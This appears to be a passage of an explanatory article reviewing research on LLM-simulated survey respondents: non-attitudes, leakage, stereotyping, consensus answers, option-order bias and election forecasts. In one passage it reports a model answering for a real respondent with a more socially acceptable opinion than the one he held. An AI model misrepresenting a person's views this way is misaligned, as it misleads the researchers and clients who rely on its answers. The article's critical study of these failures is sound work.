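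People may answer survey questions about real issues without having much of an opinion on them. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers two years apart had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean no change in anyone's relative position. Converse argued that many had no real attitude to begin with, and rejected the explanation that they had changed their minds. Other researchers have since blamed part of the instability on imprecise questions, so the share of people with "non-attitudes" remains in dispute.

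Simulated respondents should therefore say they don't know as often as human respondents do, and that rate depends on the question's format. A faithful simulation of the Public Affairs Act survey would produce opinions from about a third of the personas in the plain version and about a tenth in the version that explicitly offers the option of having no opinion. A model that identified the act as fictitious and declined every time would simulate the public poorly, even though its answers would be more honest.

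*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. The researchers asked simulated respondents to rate obscure real things, such as food additives, brands and civic organisations, along with invented counterparts. They paired psyllium husk, a supplement, with the invented "Psyllyer humb". They discarded 697 of 1,158 candidate invented names because at least one of their models responded that it recognised them.

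The prompts asked for a rating from 1 to 7, and the models gave one in all but 453 of 145,560 trials. In 32,760 of these trials, the prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item, yet only 13 of those failed to produce a rating. Any reply other than a single number counted as a failure, so the experiment doesn't show how the personas would have used a don't-know option. It also has no human comparison, and many people would have picked a number under the same pressure.

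In other respects, simulated publics differ from the one Converse described. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured how strongly opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' healthcare, correlated. The correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the simulated samples as in human ones. The newest and largest model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, differed most from the human samples. Few personas had loosely connected opinions, although Converse found such people to be common.

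The personas may also be too interested in politics. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the most common answer to a question about political interest was given by 35 percent of people, 80 percent of Gemini's personas and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's. Average interest was also higher in both simulated samples than in the human sample, by 0.79 and 0.64 human standard deviations. If people with little interest in politics are the most likely to have no opinion on a zoning proposal, a sample that leaves them out will have too few "don't know" answers, even when the prompt makes that answer easy to give.

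### Personas that know too much

Assigning a persona changes how a model is supposed to answer but does not remove what it has learned. In 2023, Aher and colleagues found that simulated crowds gave the exact melting point of aluminium, a fault they called hyper-accuracy distortion. Newer models still show it.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compares simulated schoolchildren with real ones. The real children got 69 percent of the questions right on average, while the simulated ones scored close to 100 percent. More capable models were worse at imitating children. A simulator that did little more than guess averaged 38 percent, but the spread of its scores was closer to the real children's than that of any leading model.

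More data about the person being simulated doesn't necessarily help. The digital twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) drew on extensive records of real individuals, including their cognitive test results, but still tended to display perfect knowledge on questions with right answers.

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) tried to build ignorance into simulated readers by adding one feature at a time. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates answered questions on recent research before and after reading about it, and could always reply "I do not know". The table shows, in percent, how the students answered overall and how the simulated readers answered after each addition.

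| | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2 | 40.7 | 24.1 |
| Model answering directly | 91.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| + personas | 90.2 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| + answering from a short memory of the text | 77.6 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| + "I do not know" as an option | 52.9 | 8.5 | 38.6 |
| + stating a probability for each answer | 38.2 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

Personas alone changed almost nothing. The zeros in the right-hand column are weaker evidence, because the simulated readers couldn't abstain until the researchers added that option. They then abstained more often than the students did and gave far too few wrong answers. People hold false beliefs as well as lacking facts, and the model came near the students' error rate only when it stated probabilities and the program drew an answer at random according to them.

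This success relied on human data. Soós and colleagues derived their five personas from the students' own answers and used them in matching proportions. Eight in every 30 simulated readers were "heavy abstainers", instructed to choose "I do not know" unless the answer was instantly obvious. A pollster with no human answers to a new question would have no data for setting these proportions. Even with these data, the simulated readers matched how often the students didn't know something, but not which questions they didn't know.

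Base models may be better at simulating novices. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that they can reproduce many false beliefs and mistaken methods typical of real people, though usually at a lower rate. They also struggle to ignore facts that a persona would not know. The paper describes exploratory work on a second model that would estimate how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact, and let the first model use the fact only that often. But the second model would itself need accurate information about who knows what.

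A model's knowledge can affect the opinions it gives a persona even when a question has no right answer. Lee and colleagues designed their invented items to detect this. A persona with no information about either psyllium husk or the invented "Psyllyer humb" should rate the two about the same. In one test, two models were told that the persona had never heard of a real item, then asked whether the persona knew it. Each model answered 96 such questions and never claimed that the persona did. But when five models were given the same kind of statement and asked for ratings, they rated real items with a favourable record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts. The gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 points, depending on the model.

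For items with a bad record, the average gap between real and invented items was close to zero because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Personas rated real hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points lower than invented ones for safety at home. But they rated their likelihood of buying from real companies with bad records 0.63 points higher than from invented companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hazard influences the answer when the question is directly about it, and that otherwise a real name has an advantage because it is familiar. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and the type of question varied along with the type of item.

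The effects are modest on a seven-point scale. An expert persona, free to use everything the model had learned, rated good and bad items at least 2.8 points apart. Some of the gap may also come from the names. "Husk" is an ordinary word, and a person who had never heard of psyllium could guess that it comes from a plant, whereas "humb" offers no such clue. Even so, the personas' denials are a poor check on what influences their answers, because the same model produces both the ratings and the denials.

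## Are simulated answers less accurate on new and obscure questions?

In Verasight's 2025 test, GPT-4o mini came within a few points of Trump's approval rating but overstated support for limiting zoning rules by 31 points. The difference in accuracy may come from its training data, which probably held many polls about Trump and few about zoning. But the two questions also differ in how closely opinion follows party and in how many people have an opinion at all, so comparing them can't establish the cause. A better test would keep the survey and the model the same and change only how much human data the model has on each question.

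### Hiding answers from a model

Kim and Lee (2023) came close to this in *AI-Augmented Surveys*. They used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972, and reduced the answers to two options per question. The data covered 3,110 opinion questions and 68,846 people. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7b, a small open model, on some of the answers and had it predict the rest.

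The easiest version of the test hid some people's answers to a question but let the model train on other people's answers from the same year. A harder version hid everyone's answers to the question for a whole year but left the other years visible. The hardest version hid the question completely, as if the survey had never included it.

| Hidden from the model | AUROC, individual answers | Correlation, public opinion |
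|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| A whole year | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| The whole question | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The middle column shows how well the model distinguished between the two answers, where guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the correlation between the predicted and actual shares of the public holding each opinion. Squaring that correlation gives the proportion of the variation that the predictions account for, which falls from 96 percent with a year missing to 45 percent with the question missing.

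Hiding one year of answers to a question lowers accuracy only a little, because most opinions change slowly and the model can estimate the missing answers closely from neighbouring years. Accuracy drops much more when the model has no human answers to the question at all. This is the best evidence that missing data cause the errors, since the survey and the model stay the same.

A correlation of 0.67 is still well above zero, so the model had learned something about unseen questions from people's answers to other questions. Kim and Lee could hide answers only from the fine-tuning, however, and Alpaca's earlier training text could have included published results from the same survey, which may have helped. On the other hand, Alpaca is weak by current standards, and a stronger model might generalise better from the same answers.

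Kim and Lee also found lower accuracy for racial minorities, people of low socioeconomic status and people with no party affiliation. Accuracy was higher for recent opinions that divide along ideological lines.

### When a good score is only recall

Developers train language models on news articles that report poll results, so a model can repeat a survey result it has memorized. Researchers call it leakage when the answers to a test appear in the training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) points out that a test on past results therefore cannot distinguish skill at prediction from memory.

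Leakage can make a simulator look far better than it will be in use. Suppose a company tests one on 100 old questions, and the training text contains the results of 70. If the model is off by 2 points on those and by 12 on the other 30, its average error is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 points.

A client with a new question should expect an error of about 12 points, not 5.

The safest way to rule out recall is to collect the model's answers before the true answers exist, such as before an election or while a human survey is still under way. Researchers have to save the predictions before the results come in and keep the model from searching the web. They should also record the model version, because developers can change a hosted model without notice. Bisbee and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Verasight cites, got different results from the same prompt over three months.

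Researchers can also test this with unpublished data, as long as the data stay out of the training text. In a small example, Doudkin tested models on three demographic groups and found that they were no more accurate than the national figures.

Comparing a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff is cheaper, but a drop is more difficult to interpret because the later questions may be harder. Researchers can also ask the model to state the published result. A correct answer shows that the model could have recalled the result, but a failure to state it doesn't rule out its influence, because a model can learn from text it can't quote.

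Each clean test works only for models trained before researchers publish the human answers, because developers may include those answers in later training data.

Training data that lacks the exact result may still contain something close to it. A model trained on no polls from Trump's second term was still trained on hundreds from his first. For a question about a new tax, the training data may include polls on similar taxes, or only articles arguing about them. "Out-of-sample" therefore covers everything from a repeat of last year's question to a subject nobody has ever been polled on, and a good score on one kind of question is little evidence of accuracy on the other.

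### Questions that few or no surveys had asked

After three discouraging attempts, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulation they could in their study of digital twins. It was about 2 points off on Trump's approval and on which party's candidates people would support for Congress, but the error reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They conclude that simulated samples can recover the overall shape of partisan opinion on a few prominent questions but still fail on almost everything else.

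For the GPT-5.2 study in the previous section, Verasight asked pollsters and market researchers to submit their own questions. Had Verasight chosen the questions itself, it might have been expected to pick ones that models get wrong, because it sells human surveys. The simulated sample failed on both political and non-political questions.

Novelty can't explain all of those failures, because every GPT-5.2 persona gave the same answer about the value of a college degree, a subject Americans have argued about for decades.

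Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, tested questions that, to their knowledge, no survey had asked before. For the human benchmark, 420 programmers, designers and software developers in Silicon Valley answered 25 questions about their ethics, politics and work. Five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, then produced simulated versions of the survey.

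Many of the human answers were unexpected. Eighty-one percent said their chief executive's worldview strongly shaped product decisions, and 74 percent felt compelled to follow instructions that conflicted with their values. Among people working on products meant to support democracy, 68 percent said those products undermined democratic ideals. Liberals and conservatives reported similar concerns, and centrists were the least troubled by ethical problems.

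The simulated surveys looked plausible, and the models largely agreed with each other, but none reproduced the human survey's counterintuitive findings. The models erred in the same direction, so the human survey was the outlier. The lack of a party divide probably made the task harder, because the models could infer little from a persona's politics.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. If every model has a shared error s, and each also has an independent error of typical size i, the average of n models has a typical error of

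√(s² + i²/n)

If models share an error of 10 points and each also has an independent error of 4, one model is typically off by 10.8 points and the average of five by 10.2. Averaging more models reduces only the errors they don't share, and models trained on much of the same text are likely to share many.

Surprising findings are an imperfect test of models, because anything that predicts from conventional wisdom will miss results that researchers highlight for defying it. They are also more likely than ordinary findings to be partly due to chance. Chance can't explain much of the 81 percent figure, since the margin of error for 420 people is under 4 points, but it could matter more for small groups such as the developers of democratic technology. The human sample may also have been unrepresentative in ways that the margin of error doesn't measure.

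Miklian and colleagues suggest running simulated surveys before or after human ones to find out what people would conventionally expect. A researcher could then see which human answers depart from that expectation. This method makes use of the models' tendency to give conventional answers, but it still requires surveying people.

### Fourteen Senate elections

Simulated respondents have a better chance of being accurate about elections, because Americans vote largely by party and past results are public. Their answers can also be checked against the eventual vote count, which doesn't depend on a survey. In 2026, Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races before they took place.

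The researchers began with a table of 21 million combinations of place and personal traits, which they adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They drew 1,000 personas per state from the table and asked GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Asking for probabilities keeps the second most likely answer from disappearing. They finalized the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

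The main measure was the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties' candidates. This is the square root of the average squared error across races, so large misses count for more. The third row below is calculated from the two above it.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans, points | 5.7 | 3.8 |
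| Error remaining without that lean, points | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row is calculated from the other two, because the squared error equals the squared lean plus the squared variation around it. For the simulated voters, the variation is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0. The shared lean thus accounts for nearly half of the simulated forecasts' squared error, compared with about a third for the polls. The simulation may have been nearly as good as the polls at ranking the races from most Democratic to most Republican.

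Both methods understated the Democrats' advantage. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) likewise finds that polls before the election got its direction right but generally understated that advantage. The simulation may have understated it by more because it started from the 2024 electorate and had too little information about how people had changed their minds since. GPT-3, whose training data ended in 2019, also overstated Trump's share in 2020. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but a model that relies on past votes will tend to miss a swing.

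The errors were largest among young people, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents, and a far more capable model still had little information to predict from when neither party nor past behaviour determined the answer. Across groups, the simulated results correlated at 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll. They usually showed correctly which groups were more favourable to each party, but made the gaps between groups too small.

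Fourteen races are too few for a precise comparison. Even if the errors were independent, chance would typically move each root-mean-square figure by nearly a fifth. A national swing affects many races at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. The vote counts were also preliminary. The test shows that a good simulation failed to beat the polls in this election, but not that it would always lose by 2 points.

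It also doesn't isolate what GPT-6 Sol contributed, because the table of personas already included the 2024 results. A useful comparison would be a forecast that repeated each state's 2024 margin. If that forecast did as well as the simulation, the language model would have added nothing to the human data.

Verasight says elections are arguably the best case for simulated respondents. The researchers also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results were still unpublished. Once published, those results will show how well the same method predicts outcomes other than Senate votes.

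### Errors on familiar political subjects

In a September 2026 study, Pew examined whether simulated surveys could duplicate high-quality polls. Like Verasight, Pew isn't a neutral party, because it runs such polls and considers speaking to the public essential to measuring public opinion. The digital twins that Smith and five colleagues built from people's profile information did worst on Republicans and Black adults.

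Black adults make up about one in eight American adults, so a 10-point error in their answers changes the national figure by only about 1.25 points. The same error for Republicans, who make up 45 percent of the public counting independents who lean Republican, would change it by 4.5 points. A simulated poll can therefore have an accurate national figure while being badly wrong about a minority group that a client may most want to understand.

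A shortage of data is a plausible cause of the errors for Black adults. Kim and Lee found lower accuracy for racial minorities, and Verasight cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues that found simulated answers matched majority groups much better than others. Republicans are too large a group for their population size to explain the errors for them. The relevant factors are how much of the training text they wrote and how other people write about them. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, other studies have also found that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

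*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that nearly all the twins gave the same answer to some questions. The twins also exaggerated differences between groups, whereas Verasight's simulated voters understated them. Detailed profiles evidently don't ensure that a model reproduces the disagreement within a group.

Models can make consistent errors even on heavily reported subjects. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, from the poll-averaging site FiftyPlusOne, describes a 2026 study called *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* The study put questions to models daily and compared the answers with polls from the 2024 campaign. Every model overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris, often by a wide margin.

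A shortage of text about Harris is an unlikely explanation, because few people received more coverage that year. The volume of writing about a politician doesn't show what share of the public likes her. The error also favoured a Democrat, whereas Verasight's Senate forecasts favoured Republicans, so a pollster couldn't have removed both errors by shifting every simulated result in the same direction.

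### Predicting unpublished experiments

The best evidence that models can predict something new comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. If 40 percent of people support a policy without reading an argument for it and 46 percent support it after reading one, the effect is 6 percentage points.

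*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) compared real treatment effects with effects simulated by GPT-4. It used 70 social science experiments with nationally representative American samples, which included 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond to the material in each experiment.

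GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the experiments' actual results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 must have predicted these results from what it had learned about how people respond to arguments and information, since it could not have recalled them.

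This contradicts the view that models can only repeat results they have seen. It doesn't follow that they can estimate how many people support something. An experiment compares two groups, so an error that affects both disappears when one subtracts one from the other. Write T and C for the true support in the treated and control groups, and b for an error that the model makes in both:

(T + b) − (C + b) = T − C

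A model could overestimate support for a policy by 25 points and still predict the effect of an argument exactly. The effect is the difference in support between people who saw the argument and people who didn't, so an equal error in both groups cancels out. A poll estimates the level of support in a single group, so the full error remains in the result.

A correlation also ignores the size of the effects. If a model doubled every effect, predicting 12 points instead of 6 and 4 instead of 2, the correlation would still be 1. In practice, models tend to predict the right direction but too large an effect, according to the literature review in Toubia (2025), a study of digital twins.

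Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) found the same in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, which repeated 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects, with the same direction and statistical significance. It reproduced only 47 percent of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another, as when an argument persuades young people but not old ones. Only 19 percent of GPT-4's confidence intervals, the ranges meant to allow for chance, contained the original effect.

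GPT-4 also showed a statistically significant effect in 72 percent of the cases where the human study had found none, close to the 76 percent it reproduced where people did show an effect. An effect among simulated participants is therefore weak evidence that people will show one, although its direction may be informative if they do. Since these experiments had been published, leakage could have raised the score for the main effects as well.

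For someone choosing which of 20 messages to test on real people, a good guess at how they rank by effect is useful even if every predicted effect is twice its true size. Researchers can also scale the predictions down if they have enough human results to estimate the right correction.

The experiments may also be easier to predict than new opinions because the material appears in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have encountered the subject before. Researchers also tend to test ideas that they expect to work, and those kinds of expectations are common in the training text. GPT-4's success with experiments and the other models' failure with the Silicon Valley survey may both come from relying on conventional expectations, which were often right about the direction of an effect but wrong about how developers see their employers.

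### When related data are enough

Party explains much of the difference between easy and hard questions. The table below uses invented figures for support, in percent, among a public that is half Democrats and half Republicans. The first two rows show a question that divides the parties, and the last two show one that doesn't.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan question, people | 8 | 88 | 48 |
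| Partisan question, model | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Other question, people | 40 | 38 | 39 |
| Other question, model | 55 | 51 | 53 |

For the partisan question, the model has learned only which party is in favour. Both of its group estimates are clearly wrong, but the errors are in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so the topline is only 2 points off. The result depends mostly on the proportion of Democrats and Republicans, which the pollster takes from human data. On the other question, the errors are in the same direction, so the topline is 14 points off, even though the model's estimate of the gap between the parties is almost right.

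In general, if w(c) is the proportion of people in group c and e(c) is the model's error for that group, the error in the topline is

Σ w(c) × e(c), summed over all groups.

If the model makes the same error for every group, that error carries into the topline result, however many groups the pollster includes. A polarised question leaves less room for this, because each party's support is near 0 or 100 percent and the model can hardly place it elsewhere without swapping the parties' positions.

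Related data also have to remain relevant. A model can apply the link between party and approval of Trump from his first term to his second because the link still holds. If a new issue splits a party, or if people without a firm party change sides, a model relying on the older pattern will give a confident but outdated answer, because nothing in the older data shows that the pattern has changed.

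For the city considering a congestion charge, a model might reasonably predict that people who drive to work will oppose it more than people who cycle, and that promising to spend the money on buses will increase support. Similar charges elsewhere provide evidence for the direction of both effects. But nobody has measured support in that city, so the model has little basis for predicting whether 30 or 45 percent of residents would accept the charge. The same problem arises with a new product that no one has bought yet. A past survey of the same residents on a similar charge would improve the estimate far more than another thousand personas.

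## What models put in place of missing data

A survey about a congestion charge might include a simulated 45-year-old nurse who lives in the suburbs and votes for a left-wing party. If the training data don't show what such nurses think of the charge, a model can fall back on a stereotype of her group, a view few people would object to, or a cue in the question's format, such as which option comes first.

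### The group stereotype

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated answers with real answers from two large surveys. It used 10 General Social Survey questions that Americans answered between 2016 and 2024, and 16 World Values Survey questions answered in 63 countries. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each question, they gave each model the demographic profiles of about 100 real people. For each profile, the model either chose one answer or gave a probability for each option.

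To detect stereotyping, researchers calculated the share of the variation in answers that a trait such as political leaning explains. In this invented example, four liberals and four conservatives rate their confidence in banks from 0 to 10.

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap between group averages | Variation explained by politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 17% |
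| Model | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 4 | 80% |

The average rating is 6 in both rows, so a pollster who checked only the overall average would see no difference between them. Among the people, the squared distances from 6 add up to 48. If everyone gave their own group's average rating, 5 or 7, they would add up to 8. Politics therefore explains 8/48, or 17 percent, of the variation. Statisticians call this share eta-squared (η²). For the model's ratings, the squared distances add up to 40, and the group averages of 4 and 8 account for 32 of that, so politics explains 80 percent of the variation.

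In the real survey, politics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks. The share of real respondents with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories. In the models' answers, politics explained up to about 67 percent of the variation. The models may have picked up a divide from politicians and commentators that ordinary people hardly share. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, politics explained about 10 percent of the variation among people and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers.

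These are extreme cases. On the American survey, the models' share typically exceeded the human one by 3 to 10 percentage points. The measure requires ordered answers, which only three of the ten questions have. Some of the typical excess may also be an artefact of sample size, because the human shares come from thousands of people, while the models answered for only about 100 per question. In a sample of 100, dividing people into seven groups explains about 6 percent of the variation by chance alone (6/99).

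However, chance can't account for 67 percent, and Pew's digital twins also exaggerated group differences. Bang and colleagues compared simulated and human samples of equal size and found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation in the simulated ones.

Models can rely heavily on demographic labels. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models a real person's demographic profile and eight of that person's survey answers, and had them predict the person's other answers. They then repeated the test with a randomly chosen person's profile in place of the real one.

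In the human survey, people earning at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account. With swapped profiles, the typical model produced a 51-point gap when answers were grouped by the income stated in the prompt, and a 2-point gap when they were grouped by the person's true income. A statistical model fitted to human answers also followed the false labels, but it recovered about twice as many of the real group differences from people's own answers.

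### Competing with a lookup table

If a model relies on stereotypes, a simple table of each group's usual answers might do as well as the model. Chen and colleagues built such a table from half of the real respondents. For an American, the table returns the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it uses education and race alone, and failing that, the most common answer overall.

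The table predicted 58.9 percent of individual answers to the American questions. The best language model tied with it, and the smaller Llama was about 9 points worse. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method and the strongest baseline, reached 62.2 percent. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time and the best language model 27.7 percent. Many of those questions have ten-point scales, but giving partial credit for near misses didn't close the gap.

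The comparison favours the table in one respect, because the table contains other people's answers to the question being predicted. Nobody could build such a table for a congestion charge that no survey has covered. The result shows that these models add nothing to existing data when predicting individuals, but leaves open what would predict individuals best when no data exist.

### The consensus answer

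A model can also give nearly every simulated person the same moderate or respectable answer. The clearest sign is that answers vary too little from person to person. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 ANES participants and asked for ratings of social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were reasonably close to the human averages, but individual ratings varied far less than the human ones, especially for racial and religious groups.

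The lost variation can mislead a researcher who uses simulated answers to plan a real survey. Bisbee and colleagues looked at how much more warmly partisans rate their own side than the other. The standard deviation of this difference, a measure of its spread, was 31.4 points among people and 16.1 in ChatGPT's answers. A researcher who wanted to detect whether partisan hostility had grown since 2012 would calculate from the human data that the survey needed 129 people. The same calculation with ChatGPT's answers gives only 16, and a survey that small would probably miss the change.

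More information about each person doesn't necessarily restore the variation. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area, each based on a real person's profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions planned for the next year's survey, and the researchers registered its predictions before anyone was interviewed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 in the simulation and 0.10 among people. The simulation ranked the questions well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71), but poorly by how much people disagreed (0.31).

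Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, studied the opinions models produce before they choose an answer. The researchers took 100 people from the World Values Survey and had three models write claims about each question from the viewpoint of someone with a given sex, education, religion or other trait. For half of the questions, the claims all agreed with the survey statement, whatever the trait. For example, the models produced only supportive claims for every group on whether a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas.

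Models don't always agree with the statement, though. One man, born in the 1970s with a mid-level education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. A model answering for him chose "strongly disagree" and explained that he valued education equally for both. It seems to have replaced his opinion with a more acceptable one.

Yu and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. This is plausible, but they tested no base models, so the training text could also be responsible.

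Consensus answers can leave parts of a scale empty. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models for the company Artificial Societies. On an immigration question with eleven possible ratings, people used all eleven, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave only ratings from 6 to 10. Some real respondents were hostile to immigration on that question, but no simulated ones were.

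### The order and wording of the options

When neither the question nor the persona points clearly to an answer, the way the options are presented can determine which one the model chooses. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 American census questions to 43 models, without personas, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each lettered option. All the models showed a substantial bias related to the label "A", even when "A" did not come first.

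The researchers then put the answer options in different orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model gives "accept the charge" a probability of 70 percent when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. The average is 55 percent, and the 30-point difference is the effect of order. After this correction, the base models gave nearly equal probabilities to all the options on almost every question. Their answers were split nearly as evenly on whether a woman had given birth in the past year as on whether a person was male or female, although most people answer no to the first question.

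Averaging over orders thus removes a bias without adding any information. It can even make a model look accurate when it isn't, because a model that always splits its answers evenly will appear to represent whichever group is most evenly divided.

Newer models still change their answers when the options are reordered, though by very different amounts. When Chen and colleagues reversed the options on the American questions, about 10 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 11 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed, compared with 1 and 3 percent when the same prompt was repeated. On the World Values Survey, reversing the order changed 14 and 23 percent. Rewriting the profile from a list into a sentence with the same information changed about 9 percent of the American answers.

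*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved average answers toward the later options by about a fifth of the scale's length. That test used a small model, which may explain the size of the effect. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in language models, found an average shift of only 0.03 and concluded that order hardly mattered. But it averaged over models, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out, and it measured the models' own answers rather than those of personas.

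A faithful simulation should be somewhat sensitive to how questions are presented, because people are. In an experiment on how closely Americans follow politics, reversing the order of the options lowered the share of people choosing one of them by 4.4 points. Chidichimo and colleagues found a drop of 10.6 points for Mistral Small and almost no change for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers reworded questions without changing their meaning, people gave the same answer about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time.

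### Wider gaps between groups, less variety within them

Some researchers report that models make members of a group too alike, and others that models exaggerate the differences between groups. The same answers can show both effects. In the banking example, the model doubled the gap between liberals and conservatives and also made the members of each group more alike. The wider gap alone would have raised the explained share from 17 to 44 percent, and the greater similarity within groups alone would have raised it to 50 percent. Together they raised it to 80 percent.

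Bang and colleagues measured the two changes separately. The table gives their results for three models on a survey of 14 policy questions. Each figure is the model's value divided by the human value, so 1 is a perfect match.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
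| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

ChatGPT had shown the same combination in 2023. The Democrats it simulated rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale, and their ratings varied less.

Models can also shrink or reverse the gaps between groups. When Wang and colleagues included each person's true profile and eight earlier answers, the typical difference between groups was about a fifth of its real size. Income differences held up fairly well, at 71 percent of their real size, but differences in attitude between religious groups disappeared or reversed. For example, real Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven of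 eleven models, atheists were more likely to say so.

The amount of detail in the prompt may explain part of the conflict. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) used four models to simulate people from several countries. When the prompt gave only a country, differences between countries were 1.8 to 5 times the human level. With long, detailed personas, they were only 14 to 59 percent of the human level. The researchers drew the extra traits without regard to country, which caused some of that flattening.

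The gap between groups may grow when the prompt makes a group label prominent and public debate ties that label to the question, as it does with party and climate policy. It may shrink when the label is one detail among many, or when the training text contains little about how the groups differ on the subject. The gap also depends on how answers are derived from the model. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the options, whereas choosing the most likely answer for every persona can turn a small difference between groups into a complete split.

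Group results can therefore be wrong in either direction, and a company looking for its keenest customers could end up targeting the wrong group.

### Opinions that fit together too well

Relying on a stereotype also makes a persona's answers too consistent across questions. Suppose there are two parties, party explains the same share of the variation in answers to each of two questions, and nothing else connects the answers. The size of the correlation between the answers then equals that share. If party explains 10 percent of the variation in each, the correlation is 0.1, and if it explains 40 percent, the correlation is 0.4. An exaggerated party divide will therefore link opinions on climate policy and veterans' healthcare even if nothing else in the model connects them.

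Party is only one cause of the stronger correlations between simulated opinions. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that the percentages within each party matched the human ones. Opinions on unrelated issues were still about twice as strongly correlated in Gemma's answers as in the human sample, and 1.2 times as strongly in Qwen's.

Making the answers more random weakens these links but makes the personas switch sides too often. Over ten days, real people moved from one side of an issue to the other in 8.1 percent of cases. Qwen personas given more randomness, longer backstories or instructions to be diverse did so in 15 to 18 percent of cases. Random noise can't imitate real people's individual views, which depart from their party's position but mostly stay the same over time.

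The problem extends beyond politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models complete a 68-question workplace survey using the profiles of Lithuanian employees. Ratings within a single questionnaire varied less in the simulations (standard deviation 0.79) than among people (1.19). The simulated data also showed significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none.

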